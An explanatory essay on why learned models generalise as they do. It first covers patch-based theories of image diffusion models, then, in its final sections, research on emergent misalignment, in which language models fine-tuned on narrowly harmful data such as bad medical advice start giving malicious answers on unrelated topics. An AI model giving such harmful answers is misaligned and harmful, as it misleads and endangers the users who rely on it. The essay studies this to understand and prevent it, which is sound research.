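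They then calculate the denoiser with the lowest training error among those that satisfy both constraints. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of that size in the training set, regardless of position. Its estimate is a weighted average of those patches' central pixels, with weights that fall with distance as they did for whole images. Different parts of an image can then match different training images, producing a new image made of patches from the training set. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends this theory to pixels with a fixed set of values, describes the advantage of using patches as a reduction in the number of combinations. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 784 pixels, but only 512 patches of three by three.

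Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The memorising denoiser can produce only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, the constrained denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

To test the theory, it and the trained networks were given the same starting noise, and their final images were compared. The best-matching convolutional network on each of four datasets had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop into legs independently. For a network with attention layers, which can connect any two parts of an image, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell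 to 0.77. The memorising denoiser scored 0.48 on the same images.

These predictions are impressive because they match individual outputs, not just average error. But they don't come from the architecture alone, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size in the trained networks at each noise level. One of their architectures, the **U-Net**, shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, so each output pixel could in principle depend on the entire input. Something other than a hard limit in the architecture must have made its patches small.

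### Does locality come from the network or the images?

According to Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, the cause is correlation between pixels. Their argument begins with the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. It splits an image into its principal components, multiplies each by

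variance of the component / (variance of the component + σ²)

and adds them up again.

Two pixels are enough to show how this produces locality. Suppose each has mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the weights the filter uses to estimate one of them.

| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
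| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The filter uses the other pixel only if the two are correlated, and relies on it less as the noise decreases. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not. The filter's patches are therefore local, and they shrink during generation, as Kamb and Ganguli observed.

Lukoianov and colleagues found similar patterns of sensitivity in a U-Net and an attention-based diffusion transformer, and both resembled the Wiener filter. On centred photographs of faces, an output pixel near one eye also depended on the other eye, so the patterns weren't local. In their most direct test, they added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, the network's sensitivity took the shape of the W. The architecture was the same, so the change in the data must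 have caused this.

They also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from pixel correlations and dropped translation symmetry because it didn't help. The table shows the average r² between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
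| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net, trained again with a new seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's method scores far lower here than in their own tests, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two papers used different networks, and one reports averages and the other medians. The last row is the more useful standard. On MNIST, a second copy of the network reproduces nearly everything about the first, while the best formula accounts for only half the variation, so much of what this learner does consistently is still unexplained.

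Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters less than the data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts this and hides pixels during training to change the correlations. But data can't be the whole explanation, because the memorising denoiser is calculated from the same images and uses every pixel to select which image to copy. Pixel correlations lead to local patches only for a learner that relies on correlations. The Wiener filter relies on them because it has to be linear, and linearity is itself a strong inductive bias.

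Levine and Weiss (2026) tested this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* by keeping the data fixed and changing the network. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from each, starting from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training images, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels (the separate feature maps in each layer) made the faces blurry, although each output pixel could still depend on an equally large area of the input.

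They also prove that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser always generates a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as its training data. Two datasets that share these statistics therefore lead to the same generated images, however different the datasets look. The architecture determines which statistics matter. A denoiser made of polynomials of degree d, for example, also depends on averages of products of up to 2d pixel values.

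This is a convincing answer to the claim that either locality or data statistics alone is sufficient. It may overstate how much small changes matter with more data, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw that networks trained on 1,000 faces were in transition between copying and generalising. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that differently built diffusion models tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) avoids comparing architectures because it is hard to change the architecture without changing other things.

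Both sides of the dispute describe the learned function in terms of patches, and both can predict many of its outputs. They disagree about how the network came to use those patches, and better predictions wouldn't settle that. Answering that question requires training new networks, as Lukoianov and colleagues did with the added W and Levine and Weiss did with the altered U-Nets.

### Two ways to learn bad advice

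A language model's behaviour is too varied to predict in full, so researchers often name two ways of generalising that fit the same training data and ask which one the model learns. One example is **emergent misalignment**, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. When they fine-tuned models on a narrow harmful task, the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Experts surveyed before publication failed to predict this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models from three families, some with only half a billion parameters.

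In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ask why training on narrowly harmful data can make a model harmful in general. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become harmful in general. Training normally leads to the general solution, so to obtain the narrow one they added a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on non-medical prompts. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally, according to the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Models can therefore represent the narrow solution, though they don't learn it without an added constraint such as this penalty.

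They compared the two solutions on **efficiency** and **stability**. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training data with a smaller change to the model's parameters, and more stable if the fit deteriorates less when random noise disturbs those parameters. The general solution did better on both measures. This held for several kinds of change to the model, from a single vector added to its internal activity to larger adjustments of its weights, so the result doesn't depend on one way of counting parameters.

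A reader of the research update suggested why a general solution might also fit better. The narrow model has to recognise which prompts are medical, and occasional mistakes can add substantially to its loss. Suppose both models normally give the training answer a probability of ½, for a loss of 1 bit. If the narrow model misjudges 1% of medical prompts and gives those answers a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises to about 1.19 bits. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the general solution fits the data better, and the model's preference partly reflects fit rather than inductive bias in the strict sense.

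Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by training one model on one task with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None gave a better-aligned model with an equal or lower training loss. They could also predict how misaligned a model's answer to a test question would be after the harmful training, using its internal activity on that question beforehand. This suggests that much of the bias is already in the initial weights. Those weights are part of the learner, but they come from earlier training on a vast amount of text, so here too it is hard to separate the learner from the data.

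Other work casts doubt on how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the standard test is also sensitive to prompt length, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores shift substantially when different judges grade the same answers. These findings make "broad misalignment" a less definite target than a kernel eigenfunction, but they don't refute the comparison of efficiency and stability.

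### The same bias as a kernel's?

Efficiency does have an exact counterpart in kernel regression. For a network in the lazy regime, the smallest weight change that adds a function f to its output has the squared size

c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …

where cᵢ is the coefficient of f on eigenfunction i and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. A function of size 1 needs a squared change of 10 if it lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1, and 1,000 if the eigenvalue is 0.001. Without a ridge, kernel regression chooses the function that fits the training data with the smallest change. "The general solution is more efficient" would then mean that it relies more on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

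Fine-tuning seems to be close to the lazy regime, so this may be more than an analogy. One could test it by computing the original model's kernel on a mix of medical and other prompts and checking whether it predicts that bad advice will spread from one to the other.

For now, the term "inductive bias" means much less for language models than for kernels. Researchers can predict a kernel learner's error on any target. For language models, comparing two solutions shows only which one a model is more likely to learn. The comparison doesn't cover solutions nobody thought to name, like those that Atanov and colleagues' networks often learned.

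The names also reflect a choice of language. In a reply to readers, Soligo explains that "broad" refers to semantic categories, so a model trained on bad medical advice generalises broadly if its harmful answers extend beyond medicine. People find it natural to separate medicine from other subjects. But if the model's internal features group answers by whether they are harmful, giving harmful advice on every subject is a simpler rule than giving it only on medicine, because the narrower rule needs an exception for other subjects.
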